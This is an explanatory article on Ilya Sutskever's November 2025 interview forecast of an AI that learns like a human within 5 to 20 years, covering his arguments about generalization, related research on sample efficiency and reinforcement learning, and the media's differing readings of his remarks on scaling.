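# Ilya Sutskever's 2025 forecast of AI that learns like a human in 5 to 20 years

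## What exactly did Sutskever forecast?

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which aims to build AI far more capable than people. His best-known forecast comes from an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* on 25 November 2025. Near the end, Sutskever estimated that an AI that learns as well as a human was roughly 5 to 20 years away. Some reports took the interview as a sign that AI progress was ending, and others that superintelligence was near. The question and answer together took about fifteen seconds, and most of the words people quote from the forecast are Patel's.

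### Sutskever and SSI in 2025

Sutskever became known for AlexNet, an image-recognition program that he, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. AlexNet was a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its success led much of the field to work on neural networks. Sutskever later worked at Google and then became chief scientist at OpenAI. In November 2023 he took part in the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later he announced SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024).

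On its website, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it sold nothing in the meantime. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. A few months later it raised $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion, with Alphabet and Nvidia among the backers, according to Computing's *Alphabet and Nvidia back Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence*. Investors had therefore put $3 billion into Sutskever's company to build something like the system he forecast. Sutskever told Patel that Meta then offered to buy the company, that he refused, and that Gross "in some sense said yes". Sutskever took over from Gross as chief executive in July 2025, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutskever becomes Safe Superintelligence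 CEO*.

In 2025, companies began building AI models with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. In the interview, Sutskever described that text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Part of the appeal of pre-training was that nobody had to think hard about what text to include. Reinforcement learning (RL) came next. The model attempts a task, perhaps taking hundreds of thousands of steps, a grader scores the result, and training uses the score to adjust every step that led there. Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, more data and larger networks with a known recipe. Sutskever said companies love scaling as a low-risk investment, because a bigger run of the same recipe gives a better model, while research may give nothing. He expected these methods to keep improving models and earning revenue without ever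 reaching the system he forecast.

### The exchange

At 1:22:14 in the recording, just after Sutskever says that the world will truly change as AI becomes more powerful, Patel asks for his forecasts for "this system you're describing, which can learn as well as a human", and adds that it would "subsequently, as a result, become superhuman". Sutskever answers, "I think like 5 to 20." Patel asks whether he means years, and Sutskever says "Mhm." Patel then moves on to what will happen in the meantime to the companies that stick with current methods, and neither man returns to the number.

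Sutskever said only six words in this exchange and made a sound of agreement. Patel supplied the description of the system, the step from human-level learning to superhuman ability, and even the word "years". The forecast is still Sutskever's, since he answered the question and objected to nothing in it. But any argument that depends on the exact meaning of "as well as a human" or "superhuman" relies on Patel's wording.

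The exact wording is also uncertain because Patel's transcript may not be verbatim. His show notes say he wants "transcripts reworded to read like essays", and in an advertisement during the episode he tells listeners that a verbatim version would be full of fits and starts. A separate machine transcript of the audio, Dwarkesh Podcast, keeps those fits and starts. It gives the answer as "I think like 5 to 20 years", with no "Mhm". It has no speaker names, so we can't tell from it who said "years", but the numbers and the loose "like" match Patel's version. The question differs a little more, with a garbled "it's also going to be" where Patel's text has "subsequently". Both versions include "as a result", so in both the superhuman stage follows from the learning. The machine transcript is unreliable on single words (it renders "be long" as "belong" in a remark about timelines), but nothing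 in it changes the substance of the forecast.

### A superintelligent 15-year-old

When Patel said "this system you're describing", he was referring to a passage about half an hour earlier, starting at 46:47. Sutskever argues there that two terms, "pre-training" and "AGI", have shaped everyone's thinking for the worse. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work that people do. On his account, the term caught on as a reaction to narrow AI, meaning programs that could beat Garry Kasparov at chess and do nothing else. People wanted a single program that could do everything, and pre-training looked like the way to get it because more pre-training made a model better at nearly everything.

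Sutskever thinks that the two ideas together "overshot the target", because by their standard "a human being is not an AGI". A person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and makes up for it through continual learning, in which experience keeps making lasting changes to what the person can do. A good doctor can't take over a programmer's work without learning it first, so no person qualifies if an AGI must already be able to do every job. People do qualify if being able to learn the job is enough. Sutskever's point is that AI companies had been trying to build a finished expert when they should have been aiming for the ability to learn. The chatbots of 2025 knew far more than any person but learned very little once their training ended.

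Sutskever would instead build a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would not know very much, but it could be sent off to be a programmer or a doctor and learn the work. Its release would therefore include a period of trial and error on the job. Sutskever agreed when Patel described it as "a mind which can learn to do every single job", rather than one that already knows them all, and when Patel compared its arrival to a new worker joining an organisation. Later in the interview, both men call it a human-like learner, that is, an AI that can learn new skills and jobs as well as a person can.

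Sutskever uses "superintelligence" in an unusual way. The word normally means AI that is far more capable than people, and most readers will picture something that knows everything. Sutskever applies it to the eager teenager, who on the first day of work would know less than an ordinary chatbot. Patel's restatement ended "and that is superintelligence", and in the published text Sutskever says "Yes" after those words. In the machine transcript the "Yes" comes before them, so he may have been agreeing only to the description. It probably makes little difference, because he had just asked how to define a superintelligence and brought in the teenager as his answer.

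*Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Sutskever never describes the engineering behind the teenager's learning. He told Patel that he had opinions on the matter but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. He defined the system only by what it could do, which is enough to forecast a date but gives outsiders no intermediate steps to watch for.

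### From learner to superhuman

In his question, Patel assumed a machine that learns as well as a person would become superhuman. At 51:26, he had described two ways this could happen. In one, the learner becomes as good as Sutskever at AI research and improves its own learning algorithm, which makes it better still. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

The other way needs no redesign of the learning algorithm. Suppose a company runs many copies of one model and puts each copy into a different job. One learns accounting, another learns contract law, another learns to run a warehouse, and each learns about as fast as a capable human trainee. Unlike human trainees, the copies could perhaps be merged afterwards, if the company can collect what each one learned and put all of it back into one model. That model could then do every job in the economy, which would make it superhuman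 in breadth even though no copy had learned faster than a person. The argument depends on this merging, but neither man discussed whether thousands of separately learned skills would combine in one network without degrading one another.

Patel called the shared model "explicitly your vision" and asked Sutskever whether he expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever's answer was about economic growth and did not mention merging. He thought rapid growth was likely, and very rapid growth for some time "very possible", because businesses would have a strong reason to use such an efficient worker unless regulation stopped them. But he added that the world is really big and its parts move at different speeds. When Patel brought up merging again a few minutes later and called the situation precarious, Sutskever talked about releasing AI gradually so that people could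 see what it does.

Sutskever later disagreed in part with Patel's picture. He expected learners to specialise: one company would use a great deal of computing power and experience to become superb at litigation, for example, and its rivals would not want to start learning it from scratch. Patel replied that a single company could have a copy learn each job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that it would not go that way. The only reason he gave was the old joke that theory and practice differ only in practice. He was also lukewarm about a million copies of himself doing research. He expected diminishing returns because you want people who think differently, though that remark bears more on recursive self-improvement than on copies spread across different trades.

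Sutskever agreed that the target is a system that learns, that it would enter the economy much as a new worker does, and that growth would probably be rapid. He also said that such AI would be "very powerful, for sure". The single mind that pools what is learned in every job is Patel's idea, and quoting it as part of Sutskever's forecast attributes more to him than he accepted.

### The dates and what they leave open

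Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years runs from late 2030 to late 2045, counting from the day of publication. The midpoint falls in 2038, but he gave no central estimate and did not suggest that the middle of the range was more likely than either end.

Sutskever also didn't say how sure he was that the true date falls within his range, though forecasters usually do, and Patel didn't ask. If he was 90% sure, he was leaving a 10% chance that such AI would arrive before late 2030, after late 2045, or never. If he meant something more like the span of his better guesses, the chance of an outcome outside the range could be as high as 50%.

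Sutskever and his interviewer also did not agree on a test for whether the forecast had come true. "As well as a human" could refer to an average person or a gifted one, and to office work alone or to nursing and plumbing too. A laboratory might also have a working system years before customers could use it. Two people in 2035 could therefore disagree about whether the same system fulfilled the forecast.

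Patel's question contains two events, an AI learning like a human and then becoming superhuman, and "5 to 20" could date either one. The more natural reading is that it dates the human-like learner. Patel's next questions fit this reading, since they concern companies that fail to reach "this human-like learner". But the other reading is possible, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, doesn't separate the two. It gives the range once as a timeline to "a potentially superintelligent learning model" and once as a timeline to a system that can learn and become superhuman. The ambiguity matters more if the delay between the two events is long. Patel guessed that a new employee at SSI becomes productive within about six months, and if copies of the AI learned at that pace and pooled the results, the delay might be short enough to ignore. It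 could be years if specialisation and the size of the world slow things down, as Sutskever expected.

Sutskever loosens the range further elsewhere in the interview. At 43:01 Patel asks whether SSI still plans a "straight shot", meaning that it would build superintelligence without selling weaker products first. Sutskever says "Maybe", and one reason he gives for possibly changing the plan is "if timelines turned out to be long, which they might". He doesn't say how long. He may have meant the far end of his range, in the 2040s, or something beyond it.

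The other remark comes in a long answer that starts at 1:04:10, where Sutskever says that the discussion is difficult because it concerns "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". He adds that a lot depends on understanding reliable generalization, which is how dependably a system applies what it learned in training to situations that the training did not cover. The remark doesn't quite contradict his forecast, since a researcher can expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* treats it as close to a contradiction because for most of the interview he talks as if somebody will certainly build such machines, and soon. The remark does mean that the range of 5 to 20 years is an experienced researcher's guess at how long an unsolved problem will take, not an extrapolation from a trend. Sutskever said only that SSI's own ideas for solving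 the problem were promising and that he wanted to find out whether they were right.

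## Why did Sutskever think current methods would not be enough?

The unsolved problem behind the forecast is how to make AI models generalize beyond what their training covered. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he considered this their most fundamental weakness. He was right that models need far more data than people, but the evidence is more mixed on whether what they learn stays as narrow as he suggested.

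### Two bugs and two students

Sutskever was puzzled that models in 2025 did very well on hard tests yet had a much smaller effect on the economy than their scores would suggest. He gave the example of a person who asks a model to fix a bug in a program. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the person points that out, the model brings back the first one, and it can alternate between the two indefinitely.

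Sutskever had two possible explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, was that RL makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". The second involved the teams that design RL tasks, which he had heard every company had. These teams want the next model to look good on release day, so they take ideas from the tests, probably without meaning to.

Training with the tests in mind would do little harm if the skills carried over, because a model that practised on contest problems would also get better at maintaining a company's old code. The second explanation therefore holds only if models generalize poorly.

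Sutskever described two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem, memorises the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel thought the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student "but even more", because companies collect every contest problem ever written and generate variations on them.

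The first student practiced for 10,000 hours. The second reached a similar level with a hundredth of that practice and would probably pick up the next skill quickly too. Their contest scores wouldn't show this difference, so high test scores may be a poor guide to how a model will do at work. Sutskever didn't explain what makes the second student different, saying only that such people have "it" and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

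If models learn like the first student, a company has to prepare a large amount of practice for every skill it wants them to have. It can do that for contest programming, but not for every job. The text available for pre-training is also finite. A human-like learner would have to learn from whatever experience the job provides, so Sutskever didn't expect current methods to produce one.

### What a value function would add

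In reinforcement learning, the grader scores only the finished result, so the model learns nothing until the task is over. A value function estimates partway through how well the task is going. Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who carelessly loses a piece and knows at once, without finishing the game, that the last few moves were bad. A chess program with a value function can learn from losing the piece just as early.

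His other example was a model that spends a thousand steps on one approach to a mathematics or programming problem before concluding it is unpromising. Suppose the model chose the approach at step 200, gave up on it at step 1,200 and submitted a wrong answer at step 5,000. Without a value function, the first learning signal comes at step 5,000 and counts against every step, including the sensible ones. A value function provides a signal at step 1,200 and applies it to the choice at step 200, so the model learns to avoid that approach in similar problems even before it submits an answer to this one.

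Patel objected that such estimates may be hard to learn. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, according to which a solution can take many different paths. He added that programmers often try a wrong idea and then undo it, so work that looks bad halfway through may still lead to a good program. Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning" and expected companies to start using value functions if they weren't already.

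Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function. A teenager learning to drive can tell right away how badly they are driving, without a teacher scoring each turn, and can drive after about 10 hours. He suspects emotions are part of this value function. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

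Sutskever said a model can learn the same things without a value function, "just more slowly", so he didn't consider it the missing piece. In the example above, the model would eventually learn to avoid the bad approach anyway, after many more graded attempts. An earlier signal reduces the training needed, but it doesn't help the model apply a lesson from algebra to tax law. He may have understated the value function's importance a little, since a new employee gets only a few tries at most tasks, and a learner that needs thousands would never learn the job.

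### Evolution and neurons

Sutskever treats people as proof that much better learning is possible. But human vision, hearing and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so a child may inherit much of what it would otherwise have to learn through practice.

Sutskever accepts evolution as an explanation for the older skills. The teenager can learn to drive in 10 hours because their eyesight is already excellent. Sutskever was excited about cars when he was five, and he is fairly sure that he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those hardly existed while the brain was evolving, so he concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

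That reply rules out an evolved talent for programming, but programming may still rely on older, more general abilities such as planning and language, and an engineer might have to reproduce many of them. Sutskever himself believes that evolution hardcoded the emotions that guide the human value function. He can hold both views because he thinks emotions are fairly simple, and that what people inherit is therefore not "so much a complicated prior" (a prior is whatever a learner has before it sees any data). Nobody knows whether the rest of what people inherit is simple too.

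Sutskever himself raised the other objection, that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If that matters for learning, he conceded, "things might be more difficult". An artificial neuron does one simple calculation, so matching a brain might then take a much larger network than its neuron count suggests. Size could also explain some of why humans learn from less data, because larger networks usually learn more from each example. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, another LessWrong post, one commenter conceded that it is at least coherent to see the brain as a language model with 100 trillion adjustable connections that needs less data because it is so big. If that is right, more scaling would close part of the gap, which would weaken Sutskever's case for a new principle.

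### How much more data do models need?

A learner's sample efficiency is how much data or practice it needs to reach a given level. People learn language from far less data than AI models do. A 13-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). That is around 100,000 times as much language. Frank (2023) estimated that even the most literate adults have taken in at least a thousand times less language than large models.

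Llama 3 also has far more knowledge than a 13-year-old, so a fairer comparison is how much text a model needs to do something a child can do. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested whether small models could pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. After training on about 230 billion words, more than 2,000 times the 13-year-old's total, one model was right 74% of the time and a larger one about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper treats the comparison as rough because children also see and touch things and talk to people.

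Perhaps children simply get better data, since adults talk to them about things in front of them. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), the psychologist Michael Frank tested part of this idea by training copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. He compared the models with vocabulary records that parents had kept for 1,841 children.

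The children got better at learning words as they grew. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured this improvement with an exponent. An exponent of 1 means that doubling a child's experience doubles the odds that the child says a given word. The average exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five groups of children he studied. At 10.6, those odds rise about 1,500-fold when a child's age doubles. The GPT-2 models stayed around 1, so later data helped them no more than earlier data.

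This is the best evidence for Sutskever's view, because the models fell behind on similar language. But it is limited because GPT-2 is small and dates from 2019, and Frank allows that models might pick up fast word learning from other kinds of training. He suggests the children's learning may have sped up because they learned how to learn, which fits Sutskever's missing principle, but he also lists biological causes such as maturing memory and faster processing.

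Some of the gap probably comes from what transcripts leave out. A child learns what a cup is partly by dropping one, but a transcript records only the words. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of videos from the lives of children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, these models improved acceptably at grammar but gained less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

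### Learning an unfamiliar game

These figures count everything a learner has ever seen. Sample efficiency in a new job depends on how much more a learner needs to see, given an adult's decades of experience or a model's pre-training. In late 2025 people still seemed to be more efficient by this measure too. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) used a game in which players see numbers that fit a hidden concept and judge which others fit it. Someone shown only 16 might think of powers of two, or of numbers close to 16. People generalized from a single example, while the GPT model rarely went beyond the number it had seen.

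By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was beating most people at learning new games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score for a level is calculated by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the player's number and squaring the result. An AI that needs 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets 25% for that level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

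Astra scored 62.7% overall with software that let it keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Constantin (2026) credited the difference to the software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. The higher score still seems to me a fair comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

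Some of the earlier human lead may have come from the games' visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the games as text, as closely as their spatial puzzles allowed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, and people no longer finished in fewer steps.

These results contradict Sutskever's claim if it means that models are always slower than people to work out something new. They don't show that models can learn from as little data as a person sees in a lifetime, because Astra had already gone through enormous training. A game is also much shorter than a job, and it is clear to the player when a level is finished.

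### Does RL on one task help with others?

Sutskever's first student would get better at contests and little else. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. They trained a small model in one simulated environment and tested it in four others. Training on household chores raised its success at chores from 13% to 92%, but its average gain in the other four was only about 5 percentage points. Training it in a simple grid world instead cut its success at chores from 13% to under 5%. Skills carried over much better within an environment. A somewhat larger model that practised only easy online shopping tasks improved by 60 percentage points on hard ones.

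The effect also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. The researchers also found some support for Sutskever's whimsical explanation. In one model, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But the training did more than narrow the model, since about 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original.

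The choice of training tasks also matters. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), RL on mathematics improved performance in every other domain tested, but RL on the other domains either didn't improve mathematics or made it worse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that RL on open-ended conversation, scored by a model that judges the answers, also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. A company might therefore give its models much broader skills by choosing better tasks, without any new learning principle.

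The most encouraging result for current methods comes from a far larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used RL to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six outside coding tests they tried. Its score on one set of command-line tasks rose from 67% to 82%. On 20 projects that were each meant to take hours, longer than any training task, it went from one success to five.

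Their reward also discouraged the kind of failure seen in the two alternating bugs. On the 1,000 tasks that required changing an existing program, the model got partial credit for each new requirement it met, but no credit if it broke something that had worked before. In the runs that Mehta and colleagues compared afterwards, the trained model kept track of what had to keep working. So RL can reduce at least one of the failures that Sutskever found strange. The three researchers work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of training data, and they trained and tested the model only on coding. The gains still suggest that the model was not like a student who learns only contest tricks, but they don't show that a coding model could go on to learn medicine the way a person would.

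### Secrecy and commercial interest

Sutskever kept his ideas about human-like learning to himself because, he told Patel, "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He would say only that people's ability points to "some machine learning principle". Critics find this unsatisfying, and they have a good case when it comes to the dates. The argument so far is that something is missing, which doesn't show how long finding it will take and would fit a range of 2 to 5 years or 30 to 60 years just as well. Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years rests either on the ideas he withheld or on his general feel for the field.

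Secrecy is normal among competing companies and doesn't make Sutskever's idea wrong. Other researchers can test his claims about the weaknesses of current methods without knowing his solution, as the studies of children and of RL do, but they can't check whether that solution is 5 years away.

Sutskever also had a financial reason to believe that the field needed a new idea. Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. If bigger versions of current models were enough, SSI would almost certainly lose. But his rivals had just as strong a reason to believe that the field needed more computing power, so these motives are weak evidence about who was right. And a founder who cared only about impressing investors would probably not have said it could take 20 years.

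Sutskever replied that the spending gap was smaller than it looked. He said much of his rivals' money went to running models for customers, to engineers and salespeople, and to research into product features. He also argued that major ideas have been developed with little computing power. He and his colleagues built AlexNet on two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. None of its experiments used more than 64 GPUs, which he thought would be equivalent to about two of today's.

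Both examples are famous successes, but many other ideas looked good in small experiments and then failed in large ones. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. When Patel asked how SSI would tell the next transformer from 50 promising ideas, Sutskever said the company had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else. If he is right, dozens of groups have enough computing power to look for the missing principle, which makes his lower estimate of five years more plausible. But confirming the principle may take the largest computers, which belong to the companies he expects to stall.

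## Did Sutskever predict a slowdown or a short timeline?

Sutskever expected current methods to keep improving models, but he expected the human-like learner to come from a different approach. He predicted neither a general slowdown nor imminent superintelligence. Reports that quoted only his view of current methods made him sound like a pessimist, while those that quoted only the 5-to-20-year range could make superintelligence sound close.

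### The ages of research and scaling

According to Sutskever, AI had an "age of research" from 2012, the year of AlexNet, to 2020. Researchers tried many ideas to see what worked. Companies then got a recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and from scaling laws, which are formulas for how much a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow. They followed it from 2020 to 2025, a period he called the "age of scaling", though he told Patel to add error bars to the dates. He thought the field was going back to research, "just with big computers", because the text for pre-training will run out and computers are already very large.

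These periods are very loose. In a November 2024 interview that *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall* examines, Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling and that everyone was now "looking for the next thing". A year later he put most of the 2010s in the age of research. The ages make more sense as a description of what researchers focused on than as a measure of how fast AI improved.

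Sutskever complained that the age of scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", and that everyone did the same thing until there were more companies than ideas. The end of that age means that companies need ideas again, not that bigger models will stop getting better. He told Patel that anyone who wants to build the very best system still benefits from much more computing power.

He was most specific about the effect of another hundredfold increase in scale. "It would be different, for sure," he said, but he didn't think that "everything would be transformed". He didn't say how to tell a difference from a transformation, so nobody can score this claim exactly, but it is incompatible with the view that scale no longer makes a difference.

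A hundredfold increase may also have become harder to afford. Sutskever had gathered from posts on Twitter that companies were spending more computing power on RL than on pre-training. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if RL takes up 1% of a company's training budget, the company can do 100 times as much of it and only double the total, but if RL takes up half, the same increase makes the total about 50 times as large. This is a better argument for a slowdown than any that Sutskever gave, but it relies on the same hearsay. It also concerns only cost, and scaling could become too expensive while still working.

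### What the headlines did with it

In *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha wrote that pure scaling had reached diminishing returns. Marketing AI Institute wrote that the era was "hitting a wall". An online summary of the Patel interview quotes Sutskever as saying "the age of scaling is over", but those words do not appear in the part of Patel's transcript where he describes the ages of research and scaling. He says there that "it's back to the age of research again". The summary also quotes him as saying that there is only one internet, which resembles a line from his December 2024 talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. He instead told Patel that the data is "very clearly finite".

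"The age of scaling is over" is a fair paraphrase for readers who know that Sutskever meant a period when scaling crowded out other ideas. Most readers don't know that and will take the phrase to mean that scaling has stopped working.

Other headlines were closer to Sutskever's view. The Deep View's *LLMs won't get us to AGI* was at least about what large language models (LLMs) could become, and he did think something else was needed. *OpenAI cofounder says scaling compute is not enough to advance AI* quoted him on the age of research, though he thought more computing power would advance AI somewhat.

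Sutskever was estimating the total wait from November 2025, and he didn't mention an earlier date that he was postponing. *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines* (2025) incorrectly reported that he had pushed his AGI timeline "back 5-20 years", a delay that would move a 2030 forecast to between 2035 and 2050.

### "Peter out"

The best evidence for the pessimistic reading is Sutskever's statement, about an hour and six minutes into the interview, that what people are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out". Anyone who heard only that sentence would reasonably conclude that he expected progress to end.

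His next sentence is "It will continue to improve, but it will also not be 'it'." The two sentences seem to conflict, but both can be true if only progress toward a human-like learner peters out. For example, a model might get better at answering legal questions every year and still need engineers to prepare thousands of practice tasks before it could handle a new kind of case.

Patel brought up the slowdown again just after the 5-to-20-year exchange. He suggested that other companies would continue with the current approach for a couple more years until it "stalls out", and asked whether that meant revenue of no more than the low hundreds of billions. Sutskever used the same phrase but described something milder. He said the companies would all look very similar and could still make "a stupendous revenue", though maybe not profits, because they would have to work hard to stand out. This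 sounds more like a business problem than AI that has stopped improving.

### The clarification on X

Within three days of the interview, Sutskever posted a clarification on X. He wrote that one of his points "didn't come across": scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing. On 28 November, The Decoder updated its article *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), writing that he "walks back his comments about the end of scaling".

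The post mostly repeated what Sutskever had already told Patel, which was that current methods would continue to improve and that 100 times more scale would make a difference. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* had summarised the interview on the day it came out, and its author replied to the post that the point had come across and referred readers to that summary. The Decoder had written that adding more computing power and data "no longer guarantees progress". Sutskever's post contradicts that sentence more directly than it contradicts anything in the interview.

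He had said something similar while still at OpenAI. In STVP's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2024), a recording of a talk at Stanford, the interviewer asks about a remark by Sam Altman that larger language models had reached their limits. Sutskever guesses that Altman meant "the age of easy scaling has ended". He says a larger network will be better, but it will take a lot of effort and money.

Sutskever went along with Patel's phrase "stalls out", but a few days later he posted that scaling would not stall. His initial agreement, together with "peter out", gave reporters some excuse for writing about a wall. Marketing AI Institute mentioned the wall in one sentence and closely paraphrased his clarification in the next. Blockchain.News' *AI Scaling Trends* (2025) dates the post inconsistently, listing it under 28 November 2025 and then discussing it as a post from November 2023.

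Much the same argument had followed the 2024 Reuters interview in which Sutskever said that gains from pre-training had levelled off. CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* replied that pre-training was only one part of building a model, and that newer techniques applied after it were still bringing rapid gains. The field kept advancing as companies turned to RL, a shift Sutskever described to Patel as a move from one type of scaling to another.

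That history makes it unclear what counts as the current approach. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) notes that some researchers felt something more was necessary when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and that reasoning models and tool use have arrived since. If companies add a technique like that every year and one day reach a human-like learner, Sutskever could say that they needed new ideas, and his critics could say that the current approach never petered out. Sutskever didn't say how large a change would count as a new idea.

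### How short is 5 to 20 years?

The best evidence for the short-timeline reading is the low end of the range, since five years is very soon for a machine that nobody yet knows how to build. Sutskever also told Patel that SSI had made "quite good progress" over the past year. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* notes that the first line on the company's website is "Superintelligence is within reach". Stephen's Lighthouse's *Ilya Sutskever Breaks Silence on AI's Future* (2025) treats the range as a real forecast and says that, despite its width, he was "not hedging". That seems right, since a person who thought such a system might be a century away wouldn't stop at 20 years.

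Frontier Voices, a website that compares AI leaders' opinions, makes Sutskever's timeline too short. It places him with Altman and Amodei at the "aggressive end", one to five years from "transformative capability", but his own range is 5 to 20 years. The other popular reading of Sutskever also appears on the site, on a page that says he announced the end of pure scaling.

Whether his forecast was short also depends on whose forecasts we compare it with, and those forecasts gave dates for different events. The forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was for something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", according to Business Insider's *Here's how far we are from AGI*. Fortune (2025) quoted his view that it "could come as early as 2026". That was his earliest plausible date, so it should be compared with the early end of Sutskever's range, late 2030. Amodei's geniuses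 would already be experts, while Sutskever's eager teenager would start out knowing little, so a company could build one without the other.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The title made their forecast look more definite than it was. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

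Such estimates can change quickly. In late 2024 Business Insider reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AI able to reason as well as people was at least a decade away. By January 2025 he was saying AGI was probably three to five years away.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, expected a "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents that others had announced. He meant that autonomous AI systems would need about ten years to become as useful as an employee. According to *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines*, he cited a 2.5% success rate for the best agents on freelance projects. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought human-level AI would need a different design from language models. The article fairly groups both men with Sutskever as people who doubted scaling, but people who share that doubt can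 still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar point on X that November, arguing that leading researchers agreed more than the public debate suggested. He said most thought current methods were enough for a huge economic effect, but that AGI or superintelligence probably needed more breakthroughs, which the field would probably make within 20 years. His examples included Hassabis at 5 to 10 years, LeCun at about 10 and Sutskever at 5 to 20. These researchers did agree, but a limit of 20 years makes agreement fairly easy, and they were not all forecasting the same thing.

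Geoffrey Hinton, who had built AlexNet with Sutskever, gave the same range in 2023 for AI smarter than people. He wrote, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence", according to Business Insider. Counted from 2023, his range ran from 2028 to 2043, about two years earlier than Sutskever's.

### Had Sutskever changed his mind?

Sutskever had doubts about current methods at least as early as March 2023, when he told Patel in their first interview that the existing paradigm would go very far but that AGI would probably not take exactly that form. He expected AGI to take several years and declined to be more precise. Patel titled one part of that interview "New ideas are overrated", but Sutskever's emphasis had changed by 2025, when he complained that companies had too few new ideas.

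The clearest earlier date comes from July 2023, when OpenAI announced a team led by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike to control AI much smarter than people. The announcement said that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. Sutskever's 2025 range begins in late 2030, so his timeline may have lengthened a little. But "could" only means that an early date is possible, and a person can believe that and still leave the date out of a rough range. OpenAI also had a reason to mention an early date, because it had to explain why it needed the team right away.

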